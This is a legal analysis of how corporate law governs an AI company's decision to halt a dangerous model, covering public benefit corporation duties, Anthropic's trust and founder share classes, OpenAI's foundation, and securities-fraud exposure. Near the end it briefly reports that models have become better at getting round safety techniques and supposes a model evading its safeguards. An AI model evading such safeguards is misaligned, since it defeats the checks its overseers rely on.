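| People materially affected | Who could be hurt if the model stays on sale, and which customers, workers and security teams would suffer without it | The harm on each side, and any steps to soften the halt, such as continued access for a hospital |
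| The public benefit in the charter | How strong the test evidence is, what 90 days of work could establish, and whether rivals sell an equally dangerous model | Why a halt serves the stated benefit better than a partial restriction or continued sales |

The minutes should also record the strongest argument against the halt and why the majority still wanted to stop. This helps show that the directors weighed the interests before choosing.

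MPower's directors won even though nothing before the court showed that they had balanced the competing interests, because the shareholders had to allege that the directors had not. An AI company's board should not count on the same result. If a shareholder inspects the minutes and finds that they cover only the danger to humanity, she can quote them in her complaint as evidence that the board did not balance those interests.

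The PBC form matters most to a board that expects no financial return from the halt. Directors of an ordinary corporation who recorded that expectation would invite a claim of bad faith. Directors of a PBC could write that the halt will probably cost shareholders several billion dollars, that the company may never recover the money, and that they weighed this loss against the reduced danger to the public and decided the public's interest outweighed it.

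On the figures used earlier for Anthropic, a halt would put $6.7 billion of revenue at risk. If a disaster would wipe out a company worth $2 trillion, a halt that reduced the probability of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $2 billion to shareholders. An ordinary board would have to find some other advantage for shareholders to cover the remaining $4.7 billion, such as keeping key researchers. The board of a public benefit corporation could rely on the deaths or injuries that the halt might prevent among people who own no shares.

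Directors who recorded that they had given the shareholders' losses no weight would be in a weaker position, because they would have failed to meet the balancing requirement. If they had no conflict of interest, section 365(c) should still prevent a finding of bad faith on that ground, so an exculpation clause would cover any damages. But a shareholder might ask the court to order the board to reconsider. Cook mentioned section 365(c) but did not apply it, because MPower's directors had not relied on it.

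Section 365(b) refers only to directors, so it would not protect an officer who shuts the model down in an emergency. This is partly why prompt board review is valuable. If the directors study the evidence and continue the suspension, their decision, which the statute protects, replaces the officer's, and the officer remains exposed only for the first few hours or days.

### Permission without an obligation

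Critics object that a company can advertise its public purpose without acting any differently. In the 90-day example, the directors could receive the same reports on the same three interests and vote to keep selling the model. They might record that hospitals rely on it, that the evidence of danger is disputed and that its revenue pays for safety research. If they were informed and disinterested, Section 365(b) would protect them just as it would if they had voted for the halt.

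AI companies need so much capital that a board can nearly always claim that more profit now will help the mission later. Latsonas notes that OpenAI once worried that investors' demands would conflict with safety, and now says that investment makes its mission possible. He also quotes Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns most of the clothing company Patagonia. Curtis fears that the PBC form can become "greenwashing completely", because managers have wide discretion and then report on their own performance.

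In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Andrew Goldblatt argues that the public benefit corporation is a poor fit for OpenAI. He reasons that Delaware designed the form for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI began with a public purpose and used the form to justify seeking profit. He accepts that OpenAI's structure creates real friction, but thinks it does so at the wrong moments.

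Investors may instead worry that directors will give up too much profit. Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, object that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from people seeking a profit and then let self-appointed individuals decide how much of it to sacrifice. A shareholder who bought stock in a listed PBC had notice of its legal form, but she can infer little from that about how much revenue its directors would give up, or for how long.

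Defenders of the form can reply that it was never meant to force a particular decision. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter's directors, who might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to control a public forum but would have breached their duties by refusing such a high offer. PBC status is supposed to free directors from that kind of pressure, so directors of an AI company with that status who want to halt a model cannot say that their duty to shareholders prevents them.

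A legal duty to halt would also require someone to decide when a model is too dangerous to sell. In a shareholder suit, a judge with no technical training would have to choose between experts who disagree. Regulators could make this decision better, since they can set standards in advance and test models themselves.

That is a good defence of the courts' restraint, but it also means customers and voters should not treat PBC status as a safety guarantee. Directors do have to balance competing interests, and a board that refused even to discuss a halt after a serious warning would break that duty. It might also face an oversight claim, because Section 365(b) protects decisions and the board would not have made one. But only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and most of them bought their shares to make money.

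Now that Anthropic is listed on the stock market, a charity concerned about AI safety could buy $2 million of its shares and sue over a later decision to keep a dangerous model on sale. The charity would still have to overcome Section 365(b). The plaintiffs in the MPower case lost when they complained only about price, and by the same reasoning the charity might also lose if it complained only about the neglect of public safety.

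Little is known yet about how PBC boards behave under severe financial pressure. ABC News reported that few PBCs have listed shares, and that those that do, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's S-1 makes clear that the company will slow the development of more powerful models only if the rest of the industry does too. A PBC may lawfully take that position, though it concerns future models rather than a halt.

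### Giving up PBC status

A company can also stop being a PBC. Elon Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* says Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its impact every year and to publish a report, which is more than Delaware requires.

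xAI's decision to give up that status in 2024 became widely known only the following year, when CNBC reported on the company's filings with Nevada's secretary of state, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. At the time of the change, Musk was in a legal dispute with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its nonprofit commitment.

Delaware has made it easier for a company to give up its public benefit status. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) required a PBC to get approval from the holders of two-thirds of its voting stock before dropping its public benefit. The current law has no special rule. The board proposes a charter amendment, and a simple majority of the voting stock is normally enough to approve it, unless the charter requires more. Outside investors could not approve this change at Anthropic by themselves, because its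 founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most questions put to shareholders.

If a PBC halted a model and later became an ordinary corporation, a court would presumably still judge the halt by the rules in force when the board voted. But the directors would have to justify any extension of the halt under the ordinary rules, by showing how it could benefit shareholders. Shareholders who want the model back on sale may not need to change the company's form, because if they have the votes, they can elect directors who will balance the three interests differently.

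## Trusts, foundations and founders with power over the board

Shareholders who dislike a halt can normally elect new directors to end it. At Anthropic this would be nearly impossible, because a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses most of the directors, and the seven co-founders together outvote everyone else in electing the rest. At OpenAI a nonprofit chooses all the directors. Directors at either company can therefore give up revenue with less fear of losing their seats. But they can still be sued, and the people who can remove them cannot necessarily switch off a model themselves.

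### What a purpose trust is

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, such as a family's children, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. Trustees of a purpose trust hold property to achieve a stated aim, so there are no beneficiaries to sue them. If the aim is charitable, the state attorney general can sue instead. Judges traditionally refused to uphold most other purpose trusts because nobody could enforce them. Delaware allows them under Title 12, Section 3556 of its code, and the trust document can specify who may enforce the trust.

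The main asset of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a single share of Class T stock. It pays no dividends and the trustees cannot sell it, but it lets them elect directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Under the trust's purpose, which mirrors the company's, trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects.

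Anthropic picked the first trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. There are five seats, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four people who held them in late October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
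- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

None of the trustees owns equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out when it announced Bernanke's appointment.

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors were free to put safety ahead of profit, but ordinary shareholders could have voted out any director who did so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted to give directors the right incentives when its decisions would have consequences "far beyond Anthropic". A director deciding whether to give up $6.7 billion may well think about who will reappoint her. If the trustees make that choice, they lose no money when she votes for the halt.

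### Seven board seats

The trust alone fills three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, and shareholders in general fill another three. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but according to the Associated Press it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and the founders are expected to control the committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, is a member. Stock exchange rules would normally require the committee's members to be independent directors, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

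If the committee refuses consent, Anthropic's employees decide by a vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of the share offering. The same procedure applies if the trust wants to remove the seventh director without accusing them of misconduct. Anthropic created a class of stock for its employees, Class E, which carries votes on only a few matters and excludes the co-founders.

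In late October the trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The others were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei; and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. One of the trust's four seats was empty.

The empty seat matters because the trust's directors are a majority only when all four of their seats are full. They first held a majority on April 14, 2026, when Narasimhan joined the board, as Kingston, a business ethics professor, recorded. In May, Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, resigned, leaving three trust-chosen directors and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the charter in force before the share offering let the chief executive break a tie if he had no conflict of interest.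 Without such a conflict, Dario Amodei would have decided an evenly split vote on a halt that summer.

### The founders' votes and who can enforce the trust

The founders' power comes from another single share, called Class F, held by a company that the seven of them own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most questions put to shareholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Issuing new stock does not dilute that percentage. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes.

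Class F lapses if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL reports that the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms. Shareholders angry about a halt would gain real votes on directors at that point, but only on some of them in any one year. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

The founders also own ordinary shares, about 240 million each according to Lichtenberg. He also reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so each founder's holding was worth very roughly $28 billion when Anthropic was valued at $2 trillion. Although the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a founder who supports a halt still risks a great deal of money. This makes it hard to accuse them of using their votes to enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense.

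If the trustees instead stopped doing their job, for example by appointing directors who plainly don't care about safety, someone would have to take them to court. Sharma (2026), a specialist in AI standards, sets out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* who could do so under the trust agreement that Anthropic filed with its prospectus. The trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can all enforce the agreement. Outside shareholders can enforce it only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year, and they must keep that much until the litigation ends. The 10% calculation excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own.

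At a value of $2 trillion, a 10% holding would cost more than $100 billion unless non-voting shares made up over half the company. Anyone who first bought stock when trading began on November 19, 2026, cannot qualify before November 2027. By comparison, a shareholder with $2 million of stock can sue Anthropic's directors over how they balanced profit and safety. Sharma stresses that the 10% rule does not restrict other shareholder remedies. But the rule means that, in practice, almost everyone who could make the trustees follow their purpose is an insider.

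### Whether investors can end the trust

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust's rights. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change, or the trustees and directors could do so until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also make a change without any trustee's consent. The lawyers called this third way a failsafe and said the required supermajority would grow over time.

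The size of the supermajority was harder to establish. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, found thresholds as high as 85% of the general vote but doubted that these were the mechanism the company had described. In the charter as amended in September 2026, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. loops concluded that any power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

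Anthropic filed the trust agreement in October, but it is unclear from published accounts whether the supermajority route survived the share offering. If it did, and the founders' special share counts toward the vote, no supermajority could form without them. If that share is excluded, as it is under the enforcement rule, the founders' ordinary stock might still be nearly enough to block a motion needing 85%. Together they own about a tenth of the company but have a larger fraction of the votes, because partners such as Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares.

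Ending the trust would be a slow way to end a halt. Investors would have to organise and win a vote, fill the seats the trust had controlled, and persuade the new directors to put the model back on sale. The 90-day halt would probably be over by then. The threat of ending the trust matters more if the halt is permanent or the board expects to order several.

According to KSL, the company's rules would still require directors to follow its public benefit provisions even if the Class T share ended up with an owner who had no commitment to safety. This gives some protection, but the provisions would leave the new owner's directors free to balance the interests in favour of profit.

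### Who could start, refuse or reverse the 90-day halt

If the company in the 90-day example had Anthropic's structure, executives would make the first decision. Anthropic publishes rules on dangerous capabilities, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees them. Sharma reports that, under the policy, this officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how the company should proceed with developing or selling the model. They could therefore suspend the model immediately or, given the same disputed test results, leave it on sale.

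"Final" here means final within management. A company policy cannot take away the board's authority under Delaware law, so the directors could order a halt that the chief executive had refused, or end one that he had started. A worried engineer's report would naturally go to the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, thought the prospectus left some doubt about who decides whether to release a dangerous model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes him as saying he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board.

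The trustees have only indirect influence on the decision. They are entitled to advance notice of certain major actions. Before the share offering, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees can also ask the company for information, though it may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. If they read the test results and think the board has made a terrible mistake, they can argue with the directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy.

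Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) overstates the trust's power in general by saying it can stop company decisions, but the claim may be accurate in one situation. Anthropic's policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report if the company wants to go ahead mainly because rivals' systems pose similar risks anyway. A board that wanted to keep a worrying model on sale because customers could buy an equally dangerous one elsewhere might therefore need the trustees' agreement. This veto comes from the company's own policy, and Anthropic has already revised its commitments on pausing.

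| Person or group | Can they decide on a halt? | Can they replace the people who decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, until the board overrules them | No |
| Board of directors | Yes, by majority vote | It can dismiss the chief executive |
| The trust | No, apart from refusing to approve some risk reports | Three directors alone, and a fourth with consent |
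| Founders, through Class F | No | Three directors |
| Employees | No | One director, if the trust and the nominating committee disagree |
| Public shareholders | No | Only if the founders cannot agree or Class F lapses |

Suppose the trustees want a halt and every director opposes it. The trustees can replace the three directors whom they choose alone with people who will vote for a halt. If the founders' three directors vote against it, the seventh director decides. To replace that director, the trust needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. Voting against a halt is hardly misconduct, so if the committee refused, the trust would have to win over the employees. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley told the Associated Press that the trustees may not be able to remove a majority of the board.

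The employees might not side with the trust. Some would understand the danger better than anyone on the board, but many have much of their wealth in the company's stock. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that calls such employees "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about the mission. The company might change their minds by showing them the test results.

In the reverse case, the founders want to end a halt that the trust's directors support. The founders can replace their own three directors at will but cannot remove the trust's four, so the halt continues if those four vote together. If one of the four seats were empty, the board could deadlock, and the outcome might depend on whether a majority was needed to continue the halt or to end it. The board could avoid this problem by stating in its original resolution that the halt lasts for 90 days unless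 a majority votes to end it sooner.

Sharma recommends that companies settle such matters before a crisis by stating who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and who can override it. He says anyone who overrides a safeguard should record the reasons before the release. He also suggests that, before the board approves a launch, the finance chief should model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills that would continue and the effect on executives' pay. Most of these figures would be equally useful for a halt, so a board that already had them could approve one in a weekend without being careless.

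### Secure seats and lawsuits

None of these arrangements gives directors a defence in court. A trust-appointed director who votes for a halt owes the same duties as directors appointed by the founders, and the same shareholders can sue her. Her protection comes from Section 365(b) and the company's exculpation clause. The trust could keep reappointing her throughout a lawsuit, but a judge could still find that she had acted in bad faith.

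A shareholder might argue that a director who voted for the halt only did what the trustees wanted. Delaware courts do not treat directors as beholden to a shareholder merely because that shareholder elected them, and the trustees hold no equity and gain nothing from a rival's success. The argument would be stronger if messages showed that a trustee had told her to vote for the halt or lose her seat, and that she had not looked at the evidence herself. The trustees should therefore share their concerns with the directors but let them reach their own decision.

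The trust could also be sued. Since March 2025, Delaware's definition of a controlling shareholder has covered anyone with the right to elect a majority of the board. The trust probably fits, though it could argue that the consent rule for the seventh director takes it outside the definition. A controlling shareholder can owe fiduciary duties to the company, but Section 144 rules out damages against it for carelessness. A plaintiff seeking damages would have to show that the trustees acted disloyally or in bad faith, even though they had no money at stake and were pursuing the public benefit named in the company's charter.

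### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a business under it to raise money. When it reorganised that business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general.

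This power is much stronger than the one the trust has at Anthropic. The foundation can replace all the directors of the business without anyone's consent, so it could install a board that wanted a halt or dismiss a board that had ordered one.

The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee with a power that Anthropic's trustees lack. Under the memorandum, it can require changes to safety procedures and even block the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Blocking a release only delays a model, but the committee's wider power to demand safety measures could lead to a halt of one already on sale. For example, it might require a safeguard that takes engineers three months to build, and the company might have no safe way to keep selling the model in the meantime.

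Management makes the decision day to day, as it does at Anthropic. An internal advisory group assesses each OpenAI model and recommends safeguards, but chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee has to learn about a problem and choose to step in.

Whether it would do so depends partly on who the foundation's directors are. Many of them also sit on the board of the business, so they would often be supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The foundation also owns 26% of the business, and a halt would reduce the value of that stake, whereas Anthropic's trust would lose nothing. OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap between the boards. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board,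 and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings without a vote.

As part of the restructuring, OpenAI also agreed that on questions of safety and security, the directors of its business must consider only the company's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. That mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. On other questions, the directors must still balance the three interests.

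The 90-day halt would fall under the safety rule because its whole purpose is to investigate a danger. OpenAI's directors could then decide on it without asking whether the reduction in risk was worth $6.7 billion. It is less clear whether the rule covers related decisions. Refunding customers or renegotiating a computing contract looks like ordinary business, and suspending a model partly to avoid bad publicity would mix a safety question with a commercial one. Directors would be wise to study the costs anyway, in case a judge later decided that part of the decision fell outside the rule.

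A shareholder might also challenge the rule itself, because a company's charter cannot normally override a mandatory part of the statute, such as the balancing requirement in Section 365(a). OpenAI could respond that its investors accepted the rule when they took their shares and that two attorneys general had reviewed the restructuring. No court appears to have decided the point. The rule does not require directors to halt a model, because they could conclude that keeping it on sale serves humanity better.

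Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued OpenAI, arguing that it had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. A jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Directors can learn very little from the verdict about halting a product, because Musk's complaint concerned OpenAI's use of a charity's assets and he was not a shareholder objecting to lost revenue. The jury did not have to decide what the safety rule covers, when the committee must use its powers, or whether anyone could sue the foundation for failing to replace a reckless board.

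OpenAI's structure may also change again. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement should the structure make it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

### Guardians who do too much

Fried's view comes from a paper with Idan Reiter about what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They know of only three companies that have raised money from investors while giving such guardians a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Patagonia and the engineering company Bosch have mission-minded owners but no outside investors to override. Novo Nordisk has investors, but its foundation's mission fits well with making money.

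Most critics expect guardians to do too little because they will be under pressure from a company that needs investors' money and its employees' goodwill. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but they worry more that guardians will do too much. Nobody can vote the guardians out or pay them according to how well they serve humanity, so they may make an expensive decision that also sets back their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

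When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board protect the brand's social mission, but kept control of finance and operations. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about twenty years. Then in July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Customers organised counter-boycotts, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and the board and Unilever went to court against each other.

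In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Ben & Jerry's directors had thought such sales were incompatible with their mission, but their actions had made the sales permanent. Fried and Reiter add that Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value during the dispute, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and that its chief executive resigned. These events are weaker evidence than what happened to the licence, because Unilever also made an unpopular and unsuccessful £50 billion bid for another company's consumer health business in that period. It is difficult to say how much of the damage came from the ice cream dispute.

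Their other example is OpenAI's crisis in November 2023. The board of the nonprofit, which then controlled the business directly, dismissed Altman on November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. According to Fried and Reiter, the directors nearly wiped out the investors and also damaged their own cause, because some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI.

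This case supports the argument less well than Ben & Jerry's does. The paper says only that the directors apparently acted at least partly out of concern for safety, and Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. The directors also dismissed a person rather than halting a product, and investors who kept their stakes did very well afterwards.

Still, the crisis is a warning for a board that wants to halt a model. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court ordered them to reinstate him. They backed down because the staff would not work for a company without him. If most of an AI company's engineers thought a halt was foolish and threatened to join a rival, the board might have to end it within a week, however secure the directors' seats were. The company could be left weaker, with an angry workforce and the same model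 on sale.

A 90-day halt carries less of this risk than dismissing a popular chief executive, because the board can reverse it and has said when it will end. The risk grows if the directors seem not to have decided what would satisfy them. Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at only one or two companies will do society much good, since rivals without them will take over any profitable business those companies give up.

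The paper draws on only three companies, too few to show how often guardians cause harm, and it acknowledges that guardians might work well elsewhere, perhaps indefinitely. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes it describes. The prediction that few companies will deliberately copy the Ben & Jerry's arrangement seems reasonable.

### Guardians who do too little

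Morley and colleagues designed the trust with some of the same worries in mind. They wanted trustees who were independent of investors but still accountable, so they gave them one-year terms, made them consult the company about new trustees and let large shareholders enforce the trust. The shareholders' supermajority was a safeguard in case these measures failed. In their account, the founders think that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also succeeds commercially, and the company regards the trust as "a kind of modest experiment". That description is more restrained than one might expect from the lawyers who drafted the trust, since they had good reason to present it well.

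Fried and Reiter think the supermajority, which they call a kill switch, may explain why Anthropic has so far avoided a crisis like OpenAI's. It limits how much the trustees can harm investors. It also discourages the trustees from provoking investors, which makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made this objection more bluntly before the trust agreement became public. It argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The share offering has partly addressed this criticism, because Anthropic has published the agreement and the trust's right to choose directors no longer grows in stages. But the founders, who run the company, now have 50.1% of the general vote and influence over the seventh seat, so they may be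 a greater threat to the trustees' power than outside investors are.

Frazier called choosing five people for such a consequential job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Much also depends on whether they use the powers they already have. In early October, loops urged the trust to fill the seat that Kreps had left in May. The seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus at the end of the month, and while it was empty, the trust had chosen only half of the sitting directors.

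## What the company told investors about pausing

Outside investors have very little say over Anthropic's board, but they can sue over what the company told them. Suppose the company in the 90-day example announces its halt and its shares fall 10%. An investor who bought shares the week before can argue that the company already had the worrying test results when she bought, and that its public statements hid them. She does not have to show that the halt was a bad decision.

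An investor is more likely to sue over allegedly misleading statements about the pause than over the board's decision to pause. Such a suit avoids the business judgment rule, and the investor does not need to ask the board to sue first. She can also sue on behalf of everyone who bought shares while the alleged deception lasted, and any damages go to those buyers instead of the company.

An investor who sues for securities fraud has to prove deception. In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that treating shareholders unfairly is not securities fraud if nobody misled them. An investor who merely thinks the directors overreacted to weak evidence has no federal securities fraud claim.

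### Proving fraud under Rule 10b-5

The main federal fraud rule is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Only people who bought or sold shares can sue under it, so a shareholder who simply held her shares throughout has no claim. A buyer must prove four main things:

- the company made a false or misleading statement about something material, meaning important to a reasonable investor;
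- whoever made the statement knew it was misleading or was reckless about it;
- she relied on the statement;
- the deception caused her loss.

A halt affecting 40% of revenue is clearly material, but the parties would argue about when the test results became material, because the results suggested a danger without proving it. To decide whether a possible event is material, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would matter.

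Evidence can be material even when it is uncertain. Matrixx, the maker of the cold remedy Zicam, had received reports of users losing their sense of smell. It argued that it did not need to tell investors because the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in 2011. An AI company could not defend its silence just by showing that its experts disagreed.

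But silence alone is not fraud under this rule, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). The investor needs a statement that the silence made misleading. She would have one if the company had told the market that its model passed every safety test, then kept quiet about a failure it already knew of.

Intent is often the hardest element to establish. Since 1995, a complaint has had to state facts that make an inference of intent at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. If three senior researchers thought the test was flawed, the executives may honestly have believed them. Messages showing that the executives were preparing to switch off the model while praising its safety in public would be much harder to explain.

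Reliance is easier to prove for shares that trade on a large exchange, because courts presume that public statements affect the price and that buyers rely on the price. Rule 10b-5 also covers private sales, so OpenAI's investors could sue under it before an IPO, but each would normally have to prove that they personally relied on the statement.

The investor must also separate the effect of the deception from other causes of the price change. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day of Anthropic's debut because of worries about AI. If a company announced a halt on a day like that, both sides would need economists to estimate how much of the fall in its share price the halt had caused.

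### Claims over the prospectus

A company that has recently gone public also faces a stricter claim. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement, the document that contains the prospectus, was materially false or misleading when it took effect. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, and investors usually do not have to prove that they relied on the statement.

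Directors can also be personally liable under Section 11. Everyone on the board when the registration statement took effect is a potential defendant, along with the executives who signed it and the banks that sold the shares. Directors have a defence if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document was accurate. This is stricter than Delaware's gross negligence test, and an exculpation clause does not protect them from a federal claim. The SEC considers it against public policy for a company to reimburse directors for these damages, which makes their insurance more important.

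Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in its offering at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Section 11 measures a buyer's loss from the price she paid or the offering price, whichever is lower. Suppose she paid $97, roughly the first day's closing price. If a halt reduced the price to $87, she would have no Section 11 damages because the shares would still be worth more than $83. If the price fell to $70, she could claim $13 a share, although she had lost $27. A claim covering every share sold in the offering would then come to about $14.7 billion. The company could reduce that sum by proving that something other than the misleading statement caused part of the fall.

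Many buyers might not qualify, because the Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that an investor must trace her shares to the registration statement she is challenging. This is easy for anyone who bought directly from the underwriting banks at $83, but harder for people who bought on the exchange. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, so their shares may have mixed with those from the offering almost immediately. Investors in the separate $26 billion private placement did not buy under the registration statement.

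### What Anthropic's prospectus covers

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, calculates that the discussion of risks takes up about 30% of the October filing. In it, Anthropic warns that its own public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation".

The filing also describes how the company decides whether to release a model. According to Sharma, a team first examines capabilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company then decides case by case whether to delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. NPR quotes a further warning that Anthropic may not "correctly identify which capabilities require restriction".

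These passages would help the company if it halted a model, but they mainly concern decisions before a release. A shareholder might say that she expected delays to new models, not the withdrawal of the company's bestseller. Anthropic could point to the words about restricting access and to its own record. In April 2026 it declined to release Claude Mythos to the public, the first time it had publicly judged a model too risky for that, according to *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026).

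Anthropic also told investors that it would not aim only at profit. The cover page of its October filing describes its balancing duty as a public benefit corporation. The same words appear on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, the day before the company set its share price. A buyer would find it very hard to claim she was not told that the company might give up revenue to benefit the public.

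An investor might have more success citing the filing's position that any slowing of frontier development should cover the whole industry. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic is playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If the company suspended its main model while rivals kept selling theirs, the investor could argue that the prospectus had led her to expect otherwise. The argument is weak, because pacing the development of future models is different from withdrawing one that may be dangerous now.

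General warnings about a risk do not protect a company that knows the risk has already occurred. In 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in its quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court allowed the investors' suit to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. By the same reasoning, an AI company should not tell investors that its models "could" evade their safeguards if it has just seen one do so in a way that threatens its sales.

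Anthropic told investors fairly directly in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques. Investors could still complain if the company had left out a specific and much more serious result.

### A halt soon after listing

After an early halt, investors would first ask when the company learned of the danger. Anthropic (2026) announced that its registration statement took effect on November 18, 2026, and under Section 11, courts judge the document's accuracy as of that date.

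If Anthropic suspended a model in January 2027 because of a test its researchers had run, the date of the test would largely determine which claims investors could bring.

| When the worrying result reached the company | Section 11 claim | Rule 10b-5 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 18 | Possible if the omission made the prospectus materially misleading, even by mistake | Possible if someone knowingly or recklessly misled investors |
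| After November 18, some weeks before the halt | Very weak | Possible if the company made misleading statements in those weeks |
| A day or two before the halt | Very weak | Very weak |

A company does not have to list every failed safety test in its prospectus. AI developers run many safety tests, and most failures would have little bearing on future profits. But if executives were already discussing whether to withdraw a model that produced 40% of revenue, a court would probably find that the reason for the discussion was material.

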